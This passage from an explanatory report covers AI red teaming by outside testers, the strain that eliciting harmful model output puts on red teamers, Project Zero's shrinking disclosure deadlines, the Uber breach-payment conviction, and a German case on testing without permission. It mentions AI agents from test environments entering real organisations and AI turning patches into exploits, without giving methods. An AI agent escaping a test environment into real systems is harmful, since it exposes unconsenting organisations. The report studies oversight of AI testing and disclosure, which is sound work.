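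The company also admits that its own staff are not enough. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance, which gives 18 university laboratories on six continents money to spend as they choose and recruits outside specialists for particular tests. Over the year, Microsoft worked with ten firms that test AI generally, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute allow government experts to help test its models.

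Other developers combine internal and outside testing differently. Google says its AI red team combines AI expertise with reports of what real attackers are doing. OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organisations and to let only known groups use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Its models' scores on one hacking benchmark had risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for a model released a few months later, so test results for one model could be a poor guide to the next.

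Outside testers bring knowledge that an internal team lacks, but a hired firm is only partly independent. Like Coalfire in Iowa, it works within a scope set by the client and reports to the client. It can also add risk if its test environment is not properly sealed off, which became a serious problem in the later case of AI agents that entered real organisations. University researchers with unrestricted money are freer to criticise, although Microsoft chooses whom to fund. Government institutes have the strongest claim to independence, but their agreements with Microsoft provide for help with testing and feedback, not the power to stop a release.

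The Carnegie Mellon researchers propose combining internal and external testers and requiring disclosure of what the testers recommended and how the developer responded. A developer could do this without revealing any attack. For each major product, it could publish the number of serious findings, how many it had fixed by the release date and who accepted the remaining risk.

### The strain on testers

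The work can also harm red teamers. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), Gillespie and colleagues compare them with content moderators, emergency workers and police investigators, who can develop lasting psychological symptoms from repeated contact with disturbing material. They add that there is little research on red teamers themselves.

Unlike a moderator, who reviews material that somebody else has made, a red teamer must imagine what an abuser would ask for, coax the model into producing it, record how harmful the result is and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this role-play carries risks of its own, because the tester helps to create the material. *AURA* (2024), a study of people whose work on AI exposes them to harmful content, found moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's own beliefs or watching others do so. For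 some red teamers, being better at the job could mean feeling worse about what they had made the model do. One participant in the wider study could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts involving violence or crimes against children, and another reported feeling less compassion.

Such accounts show that the harm occurs but not how common it is, and other testers have reported enjoying the work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early attempt to protect testers. Its researchers consulted professionals who had looked after moderators, gave clear warnings about the content and encouraged workers to make "resilience plans" with healthy routines and limits on their work. They also surveyed people who reviewed the resulting conversations, and most of the feedback was cheerful. However, the survey covered the reviewing, which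 doesn't require workers to invent attacks, and people who want more paid tasks have a reason to sound content.

Some teams divide topics according to what each member can bear, or work through difficult material together. Others give testers a prepared list of prompts. One red teamer in the *AURA* study found this reassuring because the words were someone else's. But a fixed list makes less use of the inventiveness the company hired the tester for. Automated attacks offer similar relief, though somebody may still have to read the worst results.

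*When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that many red teamers are not full-time employees of the companies whose models they test. They may therefore lack the benefits that would pay for treatment. A developer that buys testing from a contractor can include counselling and the right to refuse a topic in the contract. It can also keep paying for counselling after the project ends, since symptoms may continue.

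## Google Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a team of Google employees that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software and hardware. Like Microsoft's red team, it works for a large technology company, but it reports most of its findings to vendors that did not hire it, and it publishes them on a date it sets in advance. People argue about how long a vendor should have to fix a flaw before everyone, including attackers, can read about it. They seldom argue about permission to test, because a researcher can study a phone or a browser on her own equipment without entering anyone's live system.

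### How the rule works

From 2021 until November 2026, the team followed a policy it called 90+30.

1. A researcher sent the vendor a private technical description of the vulnerability, with a notice of the deadline.
2. The vendor had 90 days to make a fix available to users.
3. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days so that users could install the fix, and then published the details.
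4. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90 anyway. A vendor that expected to finish by day 104 could ask for a 14-day grace period, in which case the details came out on day 120.

In the examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team published on day 77 if a vendor released a fix on day 47, and on day 113 if the fix came on day 83. Publication means opening the original report to everyone, usually with code that demonstrates the flaw.

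The deadline drops from 90 days to seven when attackers are already using a vulnerability against real people, because secrecy then mostly keeps the victims and their defenders uninformed.

Project Zero added the extra 30 days after an experiment failed. In 2020 the team published on day 90 even when the fix arrived earlier, hoping that vendors would work faster to give their users more time to update. Willis (2021), writing for the team, reported no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches. Vendors also kept complaining that the details came out before most users had installed the fix. Willis expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team kept the 90- and 30-day periods for another four years.

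Project Zero has now returned to the 2020 rule and plans to tighten it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team had dropped the extra 30 days for users to install patches, mainly because AI now helps attackers find flaws and turn patches into attacks, as a later section explains. The team now publishes a flaw's details on day 90, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Project Zero has also dropped the grace period. For now, if a vendor fixes a flaw quickly, the details stay private for longer than before. The team used to publish on day 50 if a flaw was fixed on day 20, but now waits until day 90 unless the vendor asks it to publish sooner.

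Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of sending a report, that the report exists. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the report's date and its deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chipmaker may repair its driver, for example, before the phone makers that use the chip have added the repair to their own updates. An early notice prompts those phone makers to start asking questions. Willis did not think it would help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws.

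The team began this as a trial and has kept it under the new policy. One aim was to let the public follow a fix until it reached a user's device, and the results on that aim are poor. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of these notices, contained 57 resolved reports from 2026 as of its 3 November update. For 46 of them, the date the first user device received protection was "Unknown".

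### CERT/CC's 45 days

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon gives vendors half as long. CERT/CC (2000) announced on a security mailing list that from 9 October that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps 45 days as the default. CERT/CC shortens the period when there is evidence of exploitation and lengthens it when a fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It also negotiates publication dates with vendors and may decide not to publish at all.

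The two organisations also differ in whom they tell before publication. CERT/CC may warn other vendors, trusted experts and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements increase leaks and slow patches. A power company that runs the faulty software would understandably prefer CERT/CC's approach.

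CERT/CC, explaining its own 45-day disclosure period, calls it "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. Project Zero will test that view from January 2028.

### The case for a deadline, and the danger

Google (2010) set out the arguments for private reporting and for full disclosure and saw no particular consensus on which was safer for users. Before Google committed to deadlines, its researchers tried letting vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), in an explanation the team has since updated, recalls that many fixes took more than six months and that some never came.

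A deadline puts pressure on the vendor to fix a flaw quickly, which was Schneier's argument in 2001. It also limits how long users depend on the flaw staying secret, since somebody else may discover it. A fixed date saves the researcher from judging each vendor's excuses, which matters more when the researcher's employer competes with the vendor. By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

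Critics object that when a vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero tells criminals about a flaw that users cannot fix. The team replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. A typical report covers only one part of the chain of flaws needed for a real attack, and the team argues that anyone skilled enough to complete the chain could find or buy another flaw. The patch usually follows soon after the missed deadline, and attackers who use a published flaw are more likely to be detected.

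In return, defenders can write rules to detect an attack, check that a patch works, search for similar flaws and decide which updates are urgent. Willis listed these uses in 2021 and admitted that the 30-day delay would make them harder.

Figures from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, give the team some support. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a mean time from patch to exploitation of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before a patch exists. Attackers therefore often do not wait for anyone to report a vulnerability. But the average includes only vulnerabilities that attackers used, so it cannot show how many others stayed safe because nobody had published them.

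Project Zero's answer has also become harder to reconcile with its new policy. The answer relied on the effort needed to turn a report into an attack. Silvanovich now argues that attackers can turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. If so, a detailed report of an unfixed flaw should help them at least as much, and a 30-day deadline will probably produce more such reports. The team can still argue that attackers would have found many of these flaws anyway. The case for a short deadline therefore depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw and on whether deadlines speed up fixes.

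### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, analysed the 376 vulnerabilities the team reported under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021.

| Vendor | Average in 2019 (reports) | Average in 2021 (reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 days (61) | 64 days (11) |
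| Microsoft | 85 days (46) | 76 days (16) |
| Google | 49 days (26) | 53 days (17) |
| Linux | 32 days (12) | 15 days (5) |
| All others | 63 days (54) | 29 days (14) |

Schoen warned that the samples are small and that the averages depend on what the researchers chose to study. The second problem is serious because more than half of the improvement comes from the "others" row, which combines dozens of companies and projects and may not contain the same ones in both years. If the four named vendors had received reports in the same proportions in 2021 as in 2019, their combined average would have fallen from 68 days to 62, a much smaller improvement than the one in the headline figures.

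These figures also can't show that the deadline caused it, because every flaw in the sample had a deadline, which leaves no comparison group. Release schedules explain part of the difference between vendors. Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slow because it usually releases security updates once a month. In the open-source browsers he studied, developers published a repair to the code after nine days on average but needed another 37 to deliver it to users. A deadline may push a company to release more often, but it can't do much to speed up a repair that takes only nine days.

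Project Zero's longer history offers some evidence that deadlines led vendors to act faster. One vendor responded 40% faster to reports on the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These comparisons have the advantage of holding the vendor or product constant, but the team chose them, does not name the companies and cannot rule out other reasons for the change. The contrast with Google's earlier decade of slow fixes also suggests that deadlines helped, but it has the same weakness. Deadlines probably did help, though this evidence does not show by how much.

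Vendors usually meet the deadlines. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities reported between February 2015, when the team introduced the grace period, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, without a patch. Schoen also thought that vendors might prioritize the team's reports because they expect it to publish. The figures may therefore not be typical of how vendors handle reports from unknown researchers.

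Some of the worst recent delays have involved Google's own products. On 3 November 2026, six reports on the public list were past their deadline, and five of them concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones. Two of the Pixel flaws had been pending for 231 days, since 17 March. The team publishes these delays, so it does not seem to be protecting its employer, but its pressure does not always work inside Google either.

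### How likely is a second finder?

Let *r* be the chance that somebody else finds a given vulnerability within a year. The chance that nobody does is then 1 − *r*. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody finds it within *T* days is (1 − *r*)^(*T*/365), and the chance of rediscovery is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*T*/365).

Project Zero admits that it cannot be sure whether an attacker has already found a flaw it reports, so *r* is uncertain. The table shows the result for three assumed values of *r*.

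| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 15% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% | 29.0% |

Vendors deal with many reports, so a 3.9% risk per flaw adds up. If a company keeps 100 flaws secret for 90 days each and the yearly rediscovery rate is 15%, it should expect other people to find about four of them.

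The formula doesn't account for who the second finder is. An honest researcher would send the vendor a duplicate report, while a criminal or a spy would say nothing, so any estimate based on duplicate reports misses the finders who matter most. The formula also leaves out anyone who knew of the flaw before Project Zero did, and it treats all flaws alike, although some are much easier to find than others.

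Discoveries also don't necessarily arrive at a steady rate. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher, Himanshu Anand, who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicates in the company's bounty programme as in 2023. This suggests that rediscovery has become more common, but it doesn't give a value for *r*, because the total number of reports may also have risen.

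Even so, the formula helps in weighing a deadline. Suppose that vendors would take 180 days to fix a flaw without a deadline and 60 days with one, and that they miss the deadline for 3 flaws in every 100, as they did in Project Zero's figures. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 15%, faster fixes would prevent about five rediscoveries among the other 97 flaws. At 6%, they would prevent about two. In both cases, three flaws would become public before they were fixed.

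Publishing a flaw to the whole world is usually more dangerous than having one unknown person discover it, although the exposure may last only a few days. On these assumptions, the 90-day rule is hard to justify by rediscovery alone if the rediscovery rate is 6%, and the balance is close at 15%. At 50%, the rule would prevent about 18 rediscoveries, which makes the case for a deadline strong. This comparison leaves out other benefits of faster fixes, such as protecting users from attackers who already knew of the flaw.

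### The vendors' protest

Before settling on the new schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Help Net Security describes three objections. The main one was that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors also feared that a harsh deadline would make them fix Project Zero's findings before more severe flaws reported by others. The third objection was that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline.

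Project Zero replied that secrecy is worth less than it used to be, because attackers are more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It accepted that delay still has some short-term value, so it introduced the change in stages, but it refused to let a vendor's severity rating change the deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes its reason, that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to discover a vulnerability, "only its impact on users".

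Project Zero's own records support the vendors' first objection. Of the 57 resolved reports on the 2026 list, vendors dealt with 36 within 60 days but only 19 within 30. At that speed, a 30-day rule would have made two-thirds of these flaws public before they were fixed. The count excludes reports still open in November, some of which will turn out to be slow. Vendors have until 2028 to improve, and many will probably work faster once they have to. But going from 90 days to 30 requires a far larger improvement than any shown in the figures for 2019 to 2021.

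The objection about priorities is also fair, and Project Zero has accepted part of it. In its 2019 explanation, the team acknowledged that some vendors had put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. It hoped that more researchers would set deadlines, so that vendors would again rank flaws by their impact. That might restore the balance between reporters, but if every report has the same 30 days, a vendor with too many of them will still have to miss some deadlines. A deadline should reflect the harm a flaw could do as well as the chance of discovery. The team's best reply is that it reports only serious flaws and no longer has time to argue over each one.

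Anthropic announced on 16 November that it would set deadlines by severity, giving vendors 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins raised a different worry, that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". Silvanovich answered that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. The public list fits her claim. FreeType, a free program for drawing text, resolved its four reports within four days each, while the slowest of the five resolved Linux reports took 31 days. So the short deadline may be hardest for large manufacturers, whose fixes have to go through scheduled releases and other companies' products. Her answer does not settle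 the question of burnout, though, because volunteers can meet every deadline for a year and still not want to continue.

### Telling governments first

Project Zero cannot force vendors to meet its deadline, but the European Union has written some duties for handling vulnerabilities into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU to adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* gives 10 December 2027 as the date for full compliance, but notes that reporting duties can begin 21 months after the act entered into force in December 2024, which would be September 2026. From then, manufacturers must tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

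Unlike Project Zero's seven-day limit, this duty requires the manufacturer to send a report within 24 hours rather than produce a fix, and the report goes to officials rather than the public. Officials who learn of an attack on one company can warn others that use the same product, which the manufacturer may be slow to do if it fears embarrassment.

The worry is that these reports will give governments a collection of information about many unpatched flaws. An attacker who broke into that collection would gain more than from breaking into any one vendor, and an intelligence service might want to use a flaw before the vendor fixes it. Project Zero's experience of leaks from shared reports is a reason to take the danger seriously.

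The duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so at least one hostile group knows about each flaw before the authorities do. The collected reports are therefore less valuable than a store of flaws unknown to any attacker, but they could still do harm because other attackers may not know about these flaws yet. The risk depends on how much technical detail manufacturers must send and how many officials can read it. To warn other users, the authorities need the product's name, the signs of an attack and any temporary protection, but they don't usually need a working exploit.

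## The Uber payment: a bug bounty used to hide a breach

In December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber paid $100,000 to two men who had copied data on about 57 million of its users and drivers. Uber treated the payment as a bug bounty and had the men sign non-disclosure agreements. It did not report the theft to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. A jury later convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of concealing the theft. On appeal, he argued that Uber had given the men permission after they copied the data. The court rejected this argument, which would have made permission less certain for every researcher who takes part in a bounty.

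### How a bug bounty works

A bounty's rules name the systems outsiders may test, the methods they may use and often the rewards on offer. Staff at the company or a bounty firm it has hired triage each report by checking that the flaw is real, within scope and not already known, and ranking its severity. If the report passes, the company pays the finder. Many companies add a safe harbour promise, but it does not bind prosecutors.

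Sullivan started Uber's bug bounty programme. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed by his lawyers (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026), describes it as open to "anybody on the internet", with payments set at Uber's sole discretion. In its first 100 days, the public programme drew more than 2,000 reports, led Uber to fix over 160 flaws and cost more than $345,000, or roughly $2,150 for each flaw fixed. The other reports presumably included duplicates, mistakes and problems too small to fix. Sorting such reports takes a lot of staff time, and AI-written reports have since added to the work, as a later section explains.

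The company pays only for flaws that are found, whereas a testing firm such as Coalfire usually charges for its time even if it finds none. The finder gets money, a reputation and a chance to practise on real systems with less fear of a lawsuit. Some companies now offer bounties for flaws in AI models, although the rules for those are less settled.

Many researchers dislike the secrecy that programmes impose. A finder who agrees to it gives up the threat of publication, which, according to Schneier, makes companies act. The company can then pay her and leave the flaw unfixed. Researchers also complain that companies generally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Someone else may work for days and get nothing, with no way to check that the earlier report exists. The rule prevents friends from sharing one finding and each collecting a reward, but a company could at least show later finders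 the date of the first report and give them public credit. Finders also have little say over the price, because the company usually sets it after they have handed over the details.

### The second breach

*United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (Judge McKeown, 2025) gives the appeal court's account of the case. In 2014 a hacker found a login key to Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC then began to investigate Uber's security. The following year Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor in a computer-hacking unit.

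In May 2015 the FTC demanded extensive information about any unauthorised access to users' personal data besides the 2014 breach, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Sullivan testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say that they had stolen Uber's data and wanted a large payment to delete it. They had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found more keys in the code there and used them to copy unencrypted records, including about 600,000 driving-licence numbers.

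Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". According to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Sullivan and a lawyer assigned to his team drafted the agreements, which falsely stated that the men had taken no data. Uber paid the men in bitcoin before it knew their names, then identified them in January 2017 and made them sign the agreements again. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the theft had shown that some of it was unencrypted.

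Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreements. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, though he let other employees believe that he had. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one that required more reporting from the company.

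The hackers, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty to computer-fraud conspiracy in 2019. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious federal crime and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for prison, but Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The judgment, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to Sullivan's petition, also required 200 hours of community service. The appeals court affirmed the convictions in March 2025 and amended its opinion that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

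### Could Uber give permission afterwards?

To convict Sullivan of misprision, prosecutors had to prove that the hackers had committed a felony and that Sullivan knew it. The felony was entering Uber's computers "without authorization" and obtaining information from them, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The defence argued in the *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) that this law lets a computer's owner decide when and on what terms to authorise access. Uber had accepted the two men into its bounty programme through the agreements, so on this view their access became lawful and Sullivan had no felony to conceal.

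The argument has some intuitive appeal, since a homeowner who finds a neighbour in the kitchen can normally settle the matter by saying she doesn't mind. But at the appeal hearing, Courthouse News reported, the prosecutor, Ross Mazer, argued that Sullivan had to reinvent the whole policy to fit the hackers in. He said Sullivan had made the programme private, raised the maximum reward from $10,000 to $100,000 and put false terms into the agreement. Cariello answered that Uber could change its bounty as it liked and that there was "no bug bounty purity test". Judge Ana de Alba pointed out that the original rules had barred the use of information found with one of the cloud-storage keys. She said that changing them afterwards "does smell like a cover up".

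The court rejected the argument because "without authorization" in the law describes the act of accessing a computer, so authorization depends on whether the person had permission at that moment. The two men had none, and a later contract could not change that. Similarly, the homeowner can decide not to complain, but that does not mean she had invited the neighbour in.

Sullivan's fallback argument was that he honestly believed the agreements had made the access lawful, even if he was wrong. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief* reports Cariello's claim that Uber's in-house counsel had testified that payment made the access authorised. A security chief without legal training might well rely on that view, but Sullivan had helped prosecute a case under the same law, and he was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an email a year later.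 The false sentence in the agreements is the most damaging to his argument because, as McKeown also points out, a contract meant to authorise what the men did would have had to describe it accurately.

### Why the timing matters to every bounty

Suppose a researcher tests a company's website on Monday under its published rules and reports an embarrassing flaw. On Tuesday the company removes the site from its bounty program. If later terms could change whether earlier access was authorized, Monday's test might become a crime even though she followed the rules at the time. The court gave this danger as a reason to reject Sullivan's reading, because researchers who feared it might stop taking part in bounties.

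Companies have reasons to narrow a permission once it becomes awkward. After the arrests in Adel, the Iowa court administration maintained that it had not hired Coalfire for "forced entry", regardless of what its officials had signed. A rule that fixes permission at the time of entry protects the tester in such a dispute if she kept a copy of the terms.

Lawmakers could avoid the Monday problem with a one-way rule that lets owners grant permission late but never withdraw it for past acts. That wouldn't address the court's other objection, that hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty to make them immune. The people in the stolen records would have no say in that bargain, though they may have the most to lose. Late permission may be harmless when a researcher strays slightly out of scope and looks at nothing private, but a prosecutor can already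 decline to pursue her, so she doesn't need a rule that would also let thieves bargain for immunity.

The court settled when permission must exist, but it expressly did not decide whether publishing a bounty gives qualified researchers that permission in advance. Companies can reduce the uncertainty by stating in their rules that they authorise the testing they describe, as CISA's sample wording does, rather than only promising not to sue. They should also date each version of the rules and keep old versions public.

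### Reward or extortion

The size of Uber's payment is weaker evidence of whether it was a bounty or a ransom than what the hackers took, what they threatened and whom Uber told. Uber paid them about 46 times its early average per flaw, but a company might reasonably pay that much for a flaw that exposed the data of 57 million people.

A careful finder would have reported the exposed keys and left Uber to confirm that they worked. Downloading millions of records gave the hackers no further evidence of the flaw, only something to sell back to Uber. A finder who copies a few records by accident can say so in her first message and delete them without asking for anything in return.

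Asking about a reward isn't extortion, and warning a company that something bad will follow if it does nothing isn't always extortion either. Project Zero in effect tells vendors to fix a flaw or see it published, but it asks for no money, sets the same deadline for everyone, and publishes to help users protect themselves. Glover and Mereacre wanted money to delete other people's personal data. A researcher who has taken no data can still come close to extortion if she offers to keep quiet about a flaw for a price the company never advertised.

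Unlike an embargo, Uber's agreements were meant to hide the theft itself, and they set no date on which the men could speak. If Uber had disclosed the theft, drivers whose licence numbers had been copied could have watched for identity fraud, and the FTC could have judged Uber's promises about security against the facts.

The best defence of the payment is that it seems to have worked. Swaminathan and colleagues say that nobody spread the data, and they quote Judge Orrick's remark at sentencing that the payment and the agreements were "part of the ability to solve the problem". Finding the men and getting them to delete the records probably did protect Uber's users. However, Uber paid people whose names it did not know, and nobody can be sure that a thief has deleted every copy. Prosecutors also say that Sullivan knew the men were extorting other companies. After the deal, the men broke into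 the online-training company Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data. Even if the payment was wise, Uber could still have told the FTC about the breach.

### Are security chiefs now personally liable?

Many people in the industry took the verdict as a warning. A legal commentary on JD Supra describes Sullivan as the first corporate executive held criminally liable for mishandling a data breach. His lawyers wrote in their request for a rehearing that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over how a company handled a security incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025). A security chief must decide quickly, with incomplete information, and usually cannot decide alone what the company tells a regulator. If an honest mistake could lead to a criminal record, good candidates might refuse the job. In *Did a former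 Uber executive's conviction just make the CISO job harder*, published in *Fortune* the day after the verdict, Carpenter (2022) answered the title's question with "It's complicated".

The jury convicted Sullivan of concealment, not of suffering a breach, misjudging its severity or paying hackers. His lawyers say he was "doing his job" and never lied to the FTC. They also point out that the FTC had not asked about the bounty programme, and that its former lead counsel testified that the programme "wasn't particularly relevant". But the FTC had asked about unauthorised access to personal data, and that question still covered the theft after it was put into the bounty programme. Sullivan's approval of the encryption statements is also hard to describe as ordinary security work.

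The defence's argument about shared responsibility is stronger. Besides Sullivan, 31 employees knew about the incident as it unfolded, including Kalanick and an in-house lawyer who managed the FTC inquiry. The team also kept a detailed internal record. Prosecutors said Sullivan kept the breach from the lawyers handling the inquiry. Both accounts can be true if that lawyer heard about it from someone else. In that case, others at Uber also failed to speak up, though this does not excuse the false agreements.

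Sullivan's lawyers wanted the trial judge to tell jurors that the obstruction charge required a "nexus" between his conduct and the FTC's inquiry. In their petition, they explain that this means the conduct would naturally and probably obstruct the inquiry, and the person knew that it was likely to. Without that requirement, they argue, a prosecutor could turn everyday business decisions into crimes whenever an agency is investigating the company.

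Prosecutors eventually agreed that the offence requires a nexus but denied that jurors needed a separate instruction on it. The appeal court agreed with them. It held that the usual instructions already implied a nexus, because jurors had to find that Sullivan knew of the proceeding and intentionally and corruptly tried to obstruct it. It added that a rational jury could have found a nexus on the evidence. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, a federal appeal court in New York has required the fuller instruction. The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case and left the disagreement unresolved, so jurors in California may get less guidance on this point than jurors in New York.

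The risk to an honest security chief still looks small. A company can reduce it further by letting the security team recommend whether to pay, while lawyers who know about any open investigation decide whom to notify. Uber did not separate these decisions. If a bounty report reveals that a stranger has customers' data, the bounty staff should immediately send it to those lawyers in writing. A security chief whose team does this, and who refuses to sign a statement she knows is false, has a record showing that she did not hide the breach.

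## A German conviction and the laws on testing without permission

In January 2024, a court in the German town of Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for opening a database with a password he had found in his customer's software. The database contained the personal details of almost 700,000 online shoppers. Modern Solution, the company that had left it exposed, had reported him to the police. Unlike the Iowa testers, he had no contract with the system's owner, so the outcome depended on what the law allows without the owner's permission. The rules differ between countries, and the British and German governments have both promised to change theirs.

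### The password in the program

Modern Solution makes software that lets small online shops sell through large platforms such as Otto, Kaufland and Check24. In June 2021, a business that used the software hired the programmer to deal with a database error. He traced the error to a connection between the program and a database on Modern Solution's own servers. The program file contained the password for that connection in plain text, and every customer's copy used the same password. Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*, written for the German technology site heise online, that anyone could download the software at the time. The site's journalists confirmed that the data was accessible.

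The programmer logged in, found records of shoppers unconnected to his customer, and took screenshots. He reported the flaw to Modern Solution, and a blog about online retail made it public soon afterwards.

Accounts differ on the order of events. According to the report on the final ruling, Modern Solution was uncooperative and closed the hole only after the programmer went to the blogger to put pressure on the company. In *Modern Solution*, a report on the 2024 appeal, Scherschel writes that the publication came after the fix. The order matters in judging the programmer's conduct, because publishing first would have shown readers of the blog where to find the shoppers' data. It mattered less in court, where the charge concerned his access to the database.

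According to Scherschel's 2025 report *Modern Solution*, the company of that name told the police that the programmer was working on a competing product and wanted to harm the company. He insisted to the end that he had opened the database only to find the bug. That could be true even if he was working on a competing product, and the reported rulings do not rely on the company's allegation.

In October 2021, the police searched his home and took all his work equipment, more than two years before any court convicted him. The authorities also opened a case against the blogger but dropped it.

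### What the German courts held

Section 202a of the German criminal code punishes anyone who, without authorisation, overcomes special security to gain access to data not intended for them. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Much of the case was about whether a password that the vendor had left in its own program counts as special security.

The Jülich court at first refused to hold a trial, ruling in June 2023 that Modern Solution had not effectively protected the data. Prosecutors appealed, and the regional court in Aachen ordered the trial to go ahead. It held that a password was enough protection, and added that the programmer could have retrieved the data only by decompiling the program, or turning it back into readable code. He replied that he had simply opened the file in a text editor. The Jülich court never examined the file. The police did find signs of decompilation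 on his computers, but these dated from after he had entered the database.

His method did not affect the outcome. The Jülich judge held that lawmakers had tightened section 202a in 2007 to punish hacking as such, and that protection is sufficient if it is "not easy for everyone" to get round. The Aachen court upheld the conviction in November 2024, reasoning that the password was neither publicly known nor easy to guess. The higher regional court in Cologne found no legal error on 3 July 2025. On 15 September, three judges of the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously declined to hear the programmer's complaint. They gave no reasons, and no further appeal is possible in Germany.

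Security experts objected that a shared password in plain text is itself the flaw and can hardly count as a safeguard. The courts can fairly answer that even a weak lock shows that the owner wants visitors to stay out, and that a law recognising only good locks would leave the customers of careless companies unprotected from thieves. The Jülich reading also has precedent. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Germany's association of computer scientists, cites a Federal Court of Justice decision for the view that security must exist but need not be hard to overcome.

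However, Modern Solution had given every customer the key, including the one that hired the programmer. That customer was entitled to use the connection and could presumably let a contractor inspect it, but could not authorize him to read other shops' records. The Iowa courts had the same problem with the shared courthouse.

This limit helps to explain why the Aachen court gave the screenshots so much weight. The court said the programmer could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realised he was seeing other people's data, and the screenshots proved that he had carried on. This rule is sensible, but a researcher who stops at once has little evidence to show a company that denies the problem. The programmer could still have demonstrated the problem by recording the names of the database tables and the number of entries, or by hiding the personal details, but it is uncertain whether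 that would have satisfied the court.

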